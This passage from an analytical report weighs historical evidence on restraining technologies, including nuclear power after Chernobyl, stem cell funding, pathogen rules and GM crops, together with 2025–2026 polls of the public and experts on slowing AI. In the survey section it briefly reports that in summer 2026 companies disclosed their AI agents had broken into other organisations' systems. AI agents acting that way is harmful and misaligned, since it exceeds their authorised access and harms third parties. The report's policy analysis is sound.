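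The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, then regulating the key enabling technologies. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told The Biologist that he was disappointed that major funders had not immediately imposed a moratorium.

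## Comparisons across many technologies and natural experiments

Some researchers have gone beyond single histories by collecting cases of restraint from many technologies. Others have used natural experiments to measure how much work a restriction or an accident prevented.

### Collections of restrained technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, collects cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which someone might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The group looks for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching earlier writing. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what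 each cost society.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main source of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| **Geoengineering** (cooling the Earth, for example with reflective particles) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups who opposed experiments |
| **Nuclear power**, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition that became national, helped by accidents |
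| **Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers** | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards |

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes from these cases that social norms seem to constrain people most when regulations back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators could be fined and lose standing among doctors. It also concludes that scientists have unusual influence early on, when a field is small. Few of them studied geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

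Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its development. Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it, so when countries built fewer nuclear reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Regulators also have lopsided incentives, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

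AI Impacts' biggest doubt is whether anyone had a strong incentive to go ahead. Replacing coal with nuclear power prevents deaths from air pollution, but the utility that builds the reactor can't charge for most of that benefit. Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its COVID-19 vaccine two months earlier. If the gains would have gone mostly to the public, these are cases of companies neglecting public benefits, which is less surprising than giving up profits. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create.

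### Harrison's estimates of the influence of protest

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) asked whether protesters had ever helped to stop a technology with powerful backers. The essay responds to Mustafa Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, which uses general-purpose technologies such as electricity and printing to argue that technologies spread by default. Harrison thinks these are the wrong comparisons for judging whether AI can be restrained, because individual tinkerers developed many of those technologies, whereas a few very large companies are building advanced AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison therefore looked for technologies with commercial or strategic backing similar to AI's, and for opponents with motives similar to those of AI protesters.

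For each case Harrison estimated how much protest, including public advocacy, had raised the probability of the outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More ambitious British climate policies in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to approvals of GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift towards nuclear arms control | 20–40 |
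| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, chemicals that destroy ozone | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

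These numbers are personal judgements. Harrison spent only two to four hours researching each case, had taken part in AI protests, and warned readers that important facts might be missing. In one of the two geoengineering cases, Harvard's advisory committee put SCoPEx on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, demanded its cancellation. In the other, the British team postponed its experiment earlier on the day that campaigners published their open letter, and its lead scientist later blamed a conflict of interest over a patent. Harrison therefore gave protest less credit, which is reasonable, but the available evidence doesn't establish that the figure should be 10–30 points rather than 5 or 50.

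The estimates are also easy to misread. If protest raised the probability of a ban from 30% to 50%, it added 20 points. Given that the ban happened, and assuming protest never backfires, the chance that it wouldn't have happened without the protests is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If protest raised the probability from 80% to 100%, it also added 20 points, but that chance is only 20%. Harrison doesn't give the starting probabilities.

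Grace's and Maas's examples share a more basic problem, which is that AI Impacts and Harrison both went looking for cases of restraint. Suppose campaigners opposed 100 technologies. A researcher who studied only the ones they stopped would find determined campaigners every time, whether they had stopped ten or 90. To learn how often protest works, researchers would need a list of technologies that people opposed, chosen without regard to what happened next. They would also need similar technologies that nobody opposed, to tell whether protest works at all.

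Such collections can still suggest mechanisms to test elsewhere. Harrison excluded some potentially useful evidence, other researchers' list of 61 automated systems, for tasks such as detecting benefit fraud, that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020, many of them after protest. Harrison's reason was that governments had adopted these systems mainly to save effort, under much weaker commercial and strategic pressure than exists for frontier AI. The systems are closer to AI than nuclear weapons are, but this list also contains only cancellations.

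### Chernobyl and the slowdown in reactor building

A natural experiment avoids some of these problems by comparing groups that an event affected differently. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 is a candidate because no government or company elsewhere had planned for it. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied the 34 countries that have had a nuclear power plant. After the accident, the average country's yearly net gain in working reactors fell by about 0.3, and by about 0.7 in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985. In the other 19, it fell clearly only when the economists adjusted for national income or for each country's long-term trend.

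This is a before-and-after comparison, because every country learned of Chernobyl at the same time, leaving no unaffected country to compare against. Makarin and colleagues counted working reactors, which take years to build. Orders had slumped in the 1970s, so fewer reactors would have opened after 1986 even without the accident.

An earlier version of the research is more consistent with the accident having had an effect. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies, and an accident can delay reactors that utilities have already ordered. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Qian attributes this to the influence of energy companies, but oil prices also collapsed in 1986, which made the alternative to nuclear power cheaper. Scientific American's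 *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as only one cause of the industry's troubles.

The comparisons within countries are more convincing, but they address a different question: who took advantage of the accident. In Britain, Labour members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions each gave about one and a half more anti-nuclear speeches a year after Chernobyl, relative to other members. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such increase, and the miner-sponsored members didn't start talking more about health in general. But the gap opened only in 1987, as an election approached, and the miners had other reasons to resent nuclear power. They had lost a long strike the year before the accident, and Margaret Thatcher's government saw reactors as a way to depend less on miners.

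In the United States, fossil-fuel companies' campaign donations rose by about 40% relative to other firms' in the 1986 election cycle, although the estimate is imprecise. After the Chernobyl accident that year, members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, which had not been true before. Some companies may have given to politicians who were already changing their minds. Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident also printed more anti-nuclear articles after it. A competing industry can therefore be partly responsible for what looks like public debate restraining a technology.

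The effect of the Chernobyl accident on votes is easier to isolate in Sweden, because wind and rain determined where the radioactive fallout landed. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) compared contamination in each municipality with election results. After accounting for earlier views on nuclear power, it found that voters in places with more fallout were more likely to support the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Swedish governments still kept most of the country's reactors, so the shift in votes helped the Green Party much more than it changed nuclear power.

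Local politics may also have affected the cost of building power plants. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states during the rise of the antinuclear movement, when many environmentalists preferred coal. Nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more environmentalist politics, but coal plants didn't. This counts against explanations such as higher wages, which would have raised the cost of both. The evidence that opposition made reactors more expensive is only suggestive, because these states might also have differed for other reasons in how strictly they applied nuclear safety rules.

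Reactor building slowed in democracies and shifted elsewhere. Makarin and colleagues report that of 51 reactors under construction in 2019, three were in Western and Central Europe and two were in the United States. Chernobyl probably contributed, but the research doesn't isolate its effect.

### American limits on stem cell funding

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Researchers had to destroy embryos to obtain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for work on stem cell lines (self-renewing stocks of cells) that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still use private, state or local money for new lines, but those who also had federal grants for the old ones had to run two physically separate laboratories.

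In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the funding rule's effect on research by counting the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. For comparison they used RNA interference, a method of silencing genes, because it was also a celebrated advance of 1998 with American pioneers, but the funding rule did not affect it. In each field they compared papers from American laboratories with papers from other countries.

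An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that papers on RNA interference doubled both in the United States and abroad after 2001, and that foreign papers on stem cells doubled too. If American laboratories published 100 stem cell papers a year before then, they should have reached 200. If they reached only 125, they fell 37.5% short, even though their output grew. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences that affected both fields equally, such as the general spread of science to new countries.

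The actual shortfall was 35–40%, mostly in 2001–2003. American research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities made up nearly all the lost ground, and the shortfall was smaller for papers by Americans with foreign co-authors than for purely American ones. Furman and colleagues conclude from interviews and publication data that well-connected scientists found other money or worked with people in countries with looser rules. Harvard, for example, began raising money from private donors soon after the announcement. State governments were slower, awarding their first research grants in December 2005.

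So the restriction slowed American work for a few years and shifted some of it to richer institutions and international teams. It may also have changed the direction of research. Furman and colleagues decided against using other stem cell research as their main comparison because scientists who couldn't get funding for human embryonic cells could easily have moved to animal or adult cells. Their method would also miss a new approach that didn't build on the founding papers.

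The 35–40% shortfall is relative to other countries, several of which were increasing their own support for the research, so it doesn't measure a worldwide loss. The policy provided the first federal grants for this kind of work and did not ban it. It disappointed scientists mainly because the previous administration had led them to expect better terms. Part of the decline may have come from uncertainty around the 2000 election and from a freeze on grant applications in early 2001, before Bush announced the policy.

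### American rules on dangerous pathogens

In 2001, mailed letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States, killing five. In response, Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 to control access to dangerous microbes and toxins. Laboratories had to register, and anyone who handled the material had to pass a government security check. Unlike the stem cell policy, which limited what research the government would fund, these laws restricted who could do the research.

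In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared research on two of the regulated microbes, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws didn't cover. After 2002, more researchers and organisations worked on anthrax and Ebola and published more papers, although the team had expected the rules to concentrate work in a few institutions. But more authors also entered and left the field, and each million dollars of American funding produced far fewer papers.

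| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthrax bacterium** | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| **Ebola virus** | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| ***Klebsiella*** (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If whatever made *Klebsiella* research more expensive affected the other fields equally, the remaining increase in cost was about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. The Scientist blamed the laws in its headline, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, objected that scientists may also have turned to more expensive projects, such as animal studies in high-containment laboratories, and that universities had begun charging more of their researchers' salaries to grants. Morse worked for the agency that runs the programme and had helped to design the original rules, so he was defending his own work. But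 his objection has some merit, because funding for anthrax research surged after the attacks, and money that arrives so quickly may produce fewer papers per dollar even without new rules.

International collaboration grew on Ebola but shrank on anthrax research that didn't use live, virulent bacteria. Because that work didn't require possessing the dangerous material, the decline in collaboration is another reason not to attribute every change to the rules. Still, in surveys in 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of researchers said the rules were affecting collaboration, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security. Yet in a later survey, 93% agreed that the government should regulate these microbes.

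It is harder to tell whether the rules made anyone safer. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts and one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, but there are no comparable records from before the rules. Anyone with some training can also isolate many of the listed microbes from nature. The research grew and stayed in the country. It grew because the government was paying for more of it, even though the rules made it harder to do.

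### GM crop innovation

Restraint in one large market can affect what inventors attempt elsewhere. Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett looked for this effect in *The contraction of agbiotech product quality innovation* (2009). They tracked crops engineered to appeal to buyers, for instance by being more nutritious or keeping longer, from early research towards the market. The flow of such projects grew until the late 1990s and then shrank, around the time Europe stopped approving new GM crops.

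Companies continued to sell crops that resisted insects or tolerated weedkiller, which mainly benefit farmers. The change was therefore partly a shift away from products for shoppers, even though opponents had complained that GM food offered shoppers nothing. The evidence that Europe's halt contributed to this shift is mostly the timing. Mergers between agricultural companies and the commercial failure of some early products for shoppers may also have contributed. Europe's halt left no comparable group of GM crops unaffected, so this study provides weaker evidence of causation than the one on stem cells.

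### The missing case of a fast race between great powers

All four bodies of research suggest that restrictions and public alarm can change how much work people do, where they do it and what it costs, but none shows a technology stopping altogether. Restrictions also affected some institutions more than others. The stem cell rule did the most lasting damage at less prestigious American universities, which had fewer other sources of money. A limit on public funding for AI research would probably affect frontier companies even less than the stem cell rule affected better-funded universities, because these companies rely on private investors.

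Rivalry was also much milder in these cases than it is in AI. Several governments hoped to gain from America's stem cell policy, but none thought that falling behind would threaten its survival. The American government wanted research on anthrax and Ebola and paid generously for it. Reactors and GM crops were commercial products, and a country that refused them could usually import electricity or soya. The nuclear freeze campaign, which is in Harrison's collection, is an exception because it confronted two hostile superpowers, but it failed to win a freeze.

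The same percentage shortfall is also a shorter delay in a faster-growing field. A shortfall of 40% puts a field almost three years behind if it grows by 20% a year, but less than three months behind if it grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective compute in AI. The stem cell rule had its main effect over about two years, which would be long enough for several generations of AI models, and researchers could measure that effect only after it had faded.

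### What Germany's nuclear exit cost

Restraint can also do harm. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, examines Germany's decision to close about half its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The study used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The estimated cost to society was €3–8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the paper estimated about $12 billion and 1,100 additional deaths a year.

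The estimated cost of Germany's nuclear exit depends on what one assumes would have happened without it. Under the phase-out law that Merkel's government relaxed in 2010, some of the reactors would have closed during the following decade anyway, so part of the cost comes from closing them early and part from closing them at all. If the exit also encouraged Germans to build more wind and solar power, a comparison that assumed the same renewable output either way would miss that benefit. The total also depends on the money value that economists assign to a life.

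Opponents of nuclear power would add that the exit removed some risk of a catastrophe. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the closures would seem worthwhile only to policymakers who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of accidents. People who object to leaving radioactive waste for later generations may not accept that calculation as the right test. But coal smoke causes deaths whatever people think of reactors, and the objections reduce the estimate more than they overturn it.

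In a similar calculation for the whole world, Makarin and colleagues estimated that Chernobyl had prevented the construction of 389 nuclear plants, each of which would have saved about 816,000 years of life by reducing air pollution, for a total of 318 million years. They say this figure "should not be interpreted literally". It assumes that reactor construction would otherwise have continued at its earlier pace, and it applies pollution data from after 2000 to the 1980s and 1990s. It also counts every missing reactor as a missing plant, although many plants have several reactors.

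They also found that because democracies built few new reactors, they kept old ones running, and the average age of their reactors rose by nearly four years relative to other countries. Older reactors have more accidents, and newer designs are safer. A society that blocks new versions of a technology while still depending on the old ones can therefore increase the risk it wanted to avoid.

### Whether public opinion changes policy

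Campaigners usually need governments to act on public opinion, and political scientists disagree about how often this happens. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which American opinion on an issue had changed significantly. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of these cases, moved the opposite way in 22% and mostly stayed the same in the rest, so about two-thirds of the policy changes matched the change in opinion. Policy was more likely to match opinion when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent.

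Opinion and policy can move together without one causing the other, since an event such as a war may change both. Politicians may also persuade the public. Page and Shapiro looked at which changed first and concluded that opinion influenced policy more often than the reverse, though they warned against assuming that American government was always responsive.

Three decades later, Page and Martin Gilens reached a much bleaker conclusion. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. For each question, they estimated the views of people with middle incomes and people with incomes near the top tenth, and recorded which side the main interest groups took. Middle-income Americans often got what they wanted, but their influence fell almost to zero once Gilens and Page allowed for the views of affluent people and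 interest groups. By contrast, a proposal that one in five affluent people supported had an 18% chance of adoption, and one that four in five supported had a 45% chance.

Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%, only a slight advantage for the affluent. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that when two groups' views are so similar, the statistical method Gilens and Page used can show almost no influence for average citizens even if they have a good deal of it.

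The 53% figure also has problems because it counts a narrow disagreement the same as a wide one and leaves out organised interests, which Gilens and Page found to be influential. The replies weaken the claim that ordinary people have no influence, but don't show how much those people have. When almost everyone agrees, the data do little to separate the public's influence from that of the rich.

Both sides' data show a strong bias towards leaving things as they are. Gilens and Page found that even when about 80% of Americans favoured a change in policy, they got it only about 43% of the time. This matters for AI because companies are allowed to develop it unless a government restricts them. People who want to slow it down therefore need new laws, which their opponents only have to block.

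## Surveys and survey experiments on AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, a result pollsters have found with several differently worded questions. The share was similar before the summer of 2026, when companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Questionnaires reveal less about what people would give up for slower development, or whether they would vote for it.

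### American views of the pace

AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. It recruits its panel at random rather than accepting volunteers, so its sample is more trustworthy than most online ones. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that another 27% thought the pace was about right. People under 30 were more worried than people over 60.

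Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly", by 76% to 54%. The margins of error were 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so the 22-point gap has a margin of about 6 points and reflects a real difference between the parties. It is less certain that a majority of Republicans held this view, because 54% minus 4.7 points is just below half.

Many people also fear a catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The combined 73% covers a wide range of opinion, since someone who put the chance at one in a hundred could reasonably be "somewhat concerned". Respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%). CBS News' *Will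 AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The summer's disclosures seem to have changed these opinions little. In February, 63% told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, according to its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac University found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

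Feelings about AI may still have grown stronger. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. A focusing event can make people care more about an issue without changing which side they take, and a question about whether AI is moving too fast would not measure that change.

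### Slow, pause and ban

A question's wording can affect poll results more than the date it is asked. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Only 19% of its respondents thought the pace was about right and 2% too slow, both lower than in the AP-NORC poll, where almost everyone chose one of the three opinions. The share who said "too quickly" was nearly identical in the two polls. People without a firm view therefore seem to choose "about right" when pressed for an opinion, and the majority who think AI is moving too fast doesn't depend on them.

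Questions that offer only two options produce larger majorities. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes. Respondents couldn't choose the present pace, and "get it right" is hard to oppose. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) described a Fox News poll in which about eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. That question has the same problems, although it shows that mentioning China isn't enough to make most voters choose speed.

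Stronger proposals also win majorities if pollsters ask about them one at a time. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about both slow development and an immediate pause. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that favours regulation, cites an Ipsos poll on slowing down. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), an academic survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, reports figures from 2023 on support for a ban.

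| Proposal | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, heavily regulated development | Nearly three-quarters | Future of Life Institute |
| AI development needs to slow down | 66% | Ipsos, in Public Citizen |
| Immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds | Future of Life Institute |
| Ban on AI smarter than humans | 63% | Anthis and colleagues |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% | Quinnipiac University |
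| Slow down, as one of four options | 47% | Quinnipiac University |

When asked about separately, slowing, pausing and banning each attract support from about two-thirds of Americans, so many people must support more than one. If nearly three-quarters of the Future of Life Institute's respondents supported slow development and just under two-thirds supported a pause, more than a third must have supported both, although a company can't do both at once. When Quinnipiac made people choose, fewer than a third wanted to stop. Advocates and opponents of a pause can therefore both cite accurate poll results. Perhaps half of those who would accept a pause would be content with a slowdown, though this estimate compares surveys a year apart.

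Public support for a ban is also hard to infer from surveys. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. In it, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. Voters can oppose companies building such AI without wanting to make it a crime, and some of those surveyed might accept the same system from a government laboratory.

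The proposal with the broadest support is compulsory safety standards. Quinnipiac University found that 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent standards even if this slowed development, and 9% did not. But the only drawback in the question was slower development, which most respondents wanted anyway. They might have answered differently if the drawback had been a smaller pension or a delayed cancer drug.

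### Who should decide

Americans don't want companies to make these decisions alone. Quinnipiac University found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies wanted more power for themselves, and the same share thought they wanted to replace human workers. Yet 71% also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so some people who distrust the companies still see good in their work.

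Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said government had done too little, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In Quinnipiac University (2026) polls, the share who thought government wasn't doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In a Rutgers University survey that gave a reason for each option, 59% chose strict regulation because of the risks, and 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation.

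People trust politicians hardly more than executives. In the September AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. The Future of Life Institute found that people would most like international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to determine how the most advanced AI develops, although the two scientific groups have no power to compel companies. The companies themselves ranked fourth.

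The public may not fully share the government's reason for refusing a slowdown. In the same AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, but slightly less than half said so of competing with China. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did. People who think competition with China is less important than human control might still oppose a slowdown that applied only to American companies, but the question didn't test that.

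### Surveys in Britain and China

British opinion resembles American opinion on regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). In the survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that a government or regulator could stop the use of a product that risked serious harm. A government could meet this demand for power over how AI is used without slowing research.

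People in China view AI much more favourably than Americans do. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. In 2025 the communications firm Edelman found that 72% of respondents in China and 32% in the United States trusted AI.

Ipsos acknowledges that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and connected than the population, and some people may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. The questions were also about AI in general or products already on sale, and someone who likes a translation app may still want the state to forbid a machine that nobody can control. The surveys therefore give no reason to think that ordinary Chinese people want a race to superintelligence, but they also don't show that the public would press the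 government to slow down. Without competitive elections, the public would have fewer ways to do so.

### How much AI weighs with voters

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, AI ranked well below the cost of living as a concern. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a second AP-NORC poll, of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October.

| Issue | Named it among the most important to their vote |
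|---|---|
| Economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| War in Iran | 64% |
| AI | 35% |

Other pollsters found the same issues at the top of voters' concerns. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that the economy was very important to 84% of registered voters. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities. *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reported that voters of both parties wanted the next Congress to concentrate on living costs and ending the war.

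Thirty-five percent of adults is still a large share for an issue so new to national politics, but respondents could choose several issues. The five shares in the table add up to 337%, so the average person chose more than three, and few of the 35% can have meant that AI alone would decide their vote. AI may also influence voters through other concerns, such as jobs or electricity prices. EconoTimes reports that 30% of registered voters told Gallup that the construction of data centres was extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

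A large majority can have little influence on a legislator if few of its members care enough about the issue to change their vote. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 voters, split as in the September poll, 640 want AI slowed and 80 want it to go faster. If 2% of the first group would change their vote over AI, a legislator who blocks a slowdown loses about 13 votes. If 20% of the second group would do so, perhaps because they work in the industry, a legislator who supports a slowdown loses 16. The legislator therefore loses fewer votes by siding with the smaller group, even though the majority is eight times as large.

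Voters must also see a difference between the candidates. With 39% trusting neither party on AI, many people who care about the issue have no obvious way to vote on that concern. A party could change that by taking a clear position. Public Citizen cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI, but such a question covers only AI, while a real candidate also has a party and positions on taxes and the war.

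How often people use AI is also a poor guide to their opinion of it. In the Rutgers University survey, 48% of people who used AI every day said they were worried about it. Their subscriptions help pay for the development that worries them, but one person who gives up a chatbot does nothing to slow its maker and may lose time at work. A worried person can therefore sensibly keep using AI and vote for restrictions. This means that strong sales don't show that customers approve of the pace of development, and people who tell a pollster they are worried might not join a boycott.

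### What AI researchers think

AI researchers know more about the technology than the public does, and many work for the companies whose pace of development is being debated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest surveys of these researchers, conducted in late 2023. The survey went to people who had published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded.

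In 2023, AI researchers agreed much more on the need for safety research than on whether AI progress should slow down. Grace and colleagues asked them which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower than the current rate, 27% the current rate and 38% faster. About 70% wanted AI safety research to have more priority.

The low response rate makes all these figures less reliable. If 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, they made up about 6% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted. The true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 6%, if no nonrespondents agreed with them, to 91%, if all did. Neither extreme is plausible, but researchers who are worried or enthusiastic about AI may well be more likely than others to answer a long questionnaire about its future.

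Question wording affected experts as much as it affects the public. In 2023, some experts estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could take over every occupation on the same terms, and their combined forecast gave that an even chance by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Events have since overtaken many forecasts from 2023, but the 69-year gap is still a reason not to treat any single expert figure as a measurement.

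In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, as part of a report on the future of AI research. It asked more directly about AGI:

- 77% would give priority to AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI
- 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned even if private companies developed it
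- 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the resulting systems

By comparison, just under two-thirds of the American public supported a pause in a Future of Life Institute survey. Some of the researchers would have had to stop their own work, which gave them a professional reason to oppose a halt. They may also have thought the condition of full control was impossible to meet, since nobody fully controls present systems. Their support for public ownership is more surprising, and it conflicts with the plans of every frontier company. But the group was small and mostly academic, and a survey of company staff might find much less support.

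Experts and the public differ less on regulation than on AI's likely effects. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conference programmes, for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that government regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far. Evidently, people can be optimistic about AI without trusting companies to regulate themselves. All three surveys predate the incidents of summer 2026, so they can't show whether the incidents changed researchers' minds.

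### What foreign policy experts expect

In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey of more than 350 foreign policy specialists from around the world about AI in 2035. Respondents scored the likely coherence of AI governance from 0 to 100. More than 80% gave a score below 50, and the average was 32. They were split on whether a few actors or dozens would be able to build frontier AI, with only 10% near the middle of the scale.

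The Council then asked how various events would change these forecasts. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and just as many thought a binding international treaty would. Some 44% thought protests against AI would make governance more coherent, while 35% expected them to have minimal impact. A majority (54%) thought large protests would make little difference to who could build frontier AI.

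The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* overstates the finding about accidents by saying that experts consider an accident the most likely trigger for change. The experts rated what an accident would do if it happened, not how likely one was. They scored a treaty just as high, and few people would take that as evidence that a treaty is likely. The history of nuclear power is another reason for caution. The accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter rules and peer inspections, but the country already had a nuclear regulator. An AI accident in a country without a comparable regulator might lead mainly to argument.

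Only 5% of the specialists expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. They considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules, and almost 70% expected frontier companies to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. The specialists know more about diplomacy than about machine learning. Officials who believe these forecasts may put off acting until an accident makes it easier.

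### Experiments with messages

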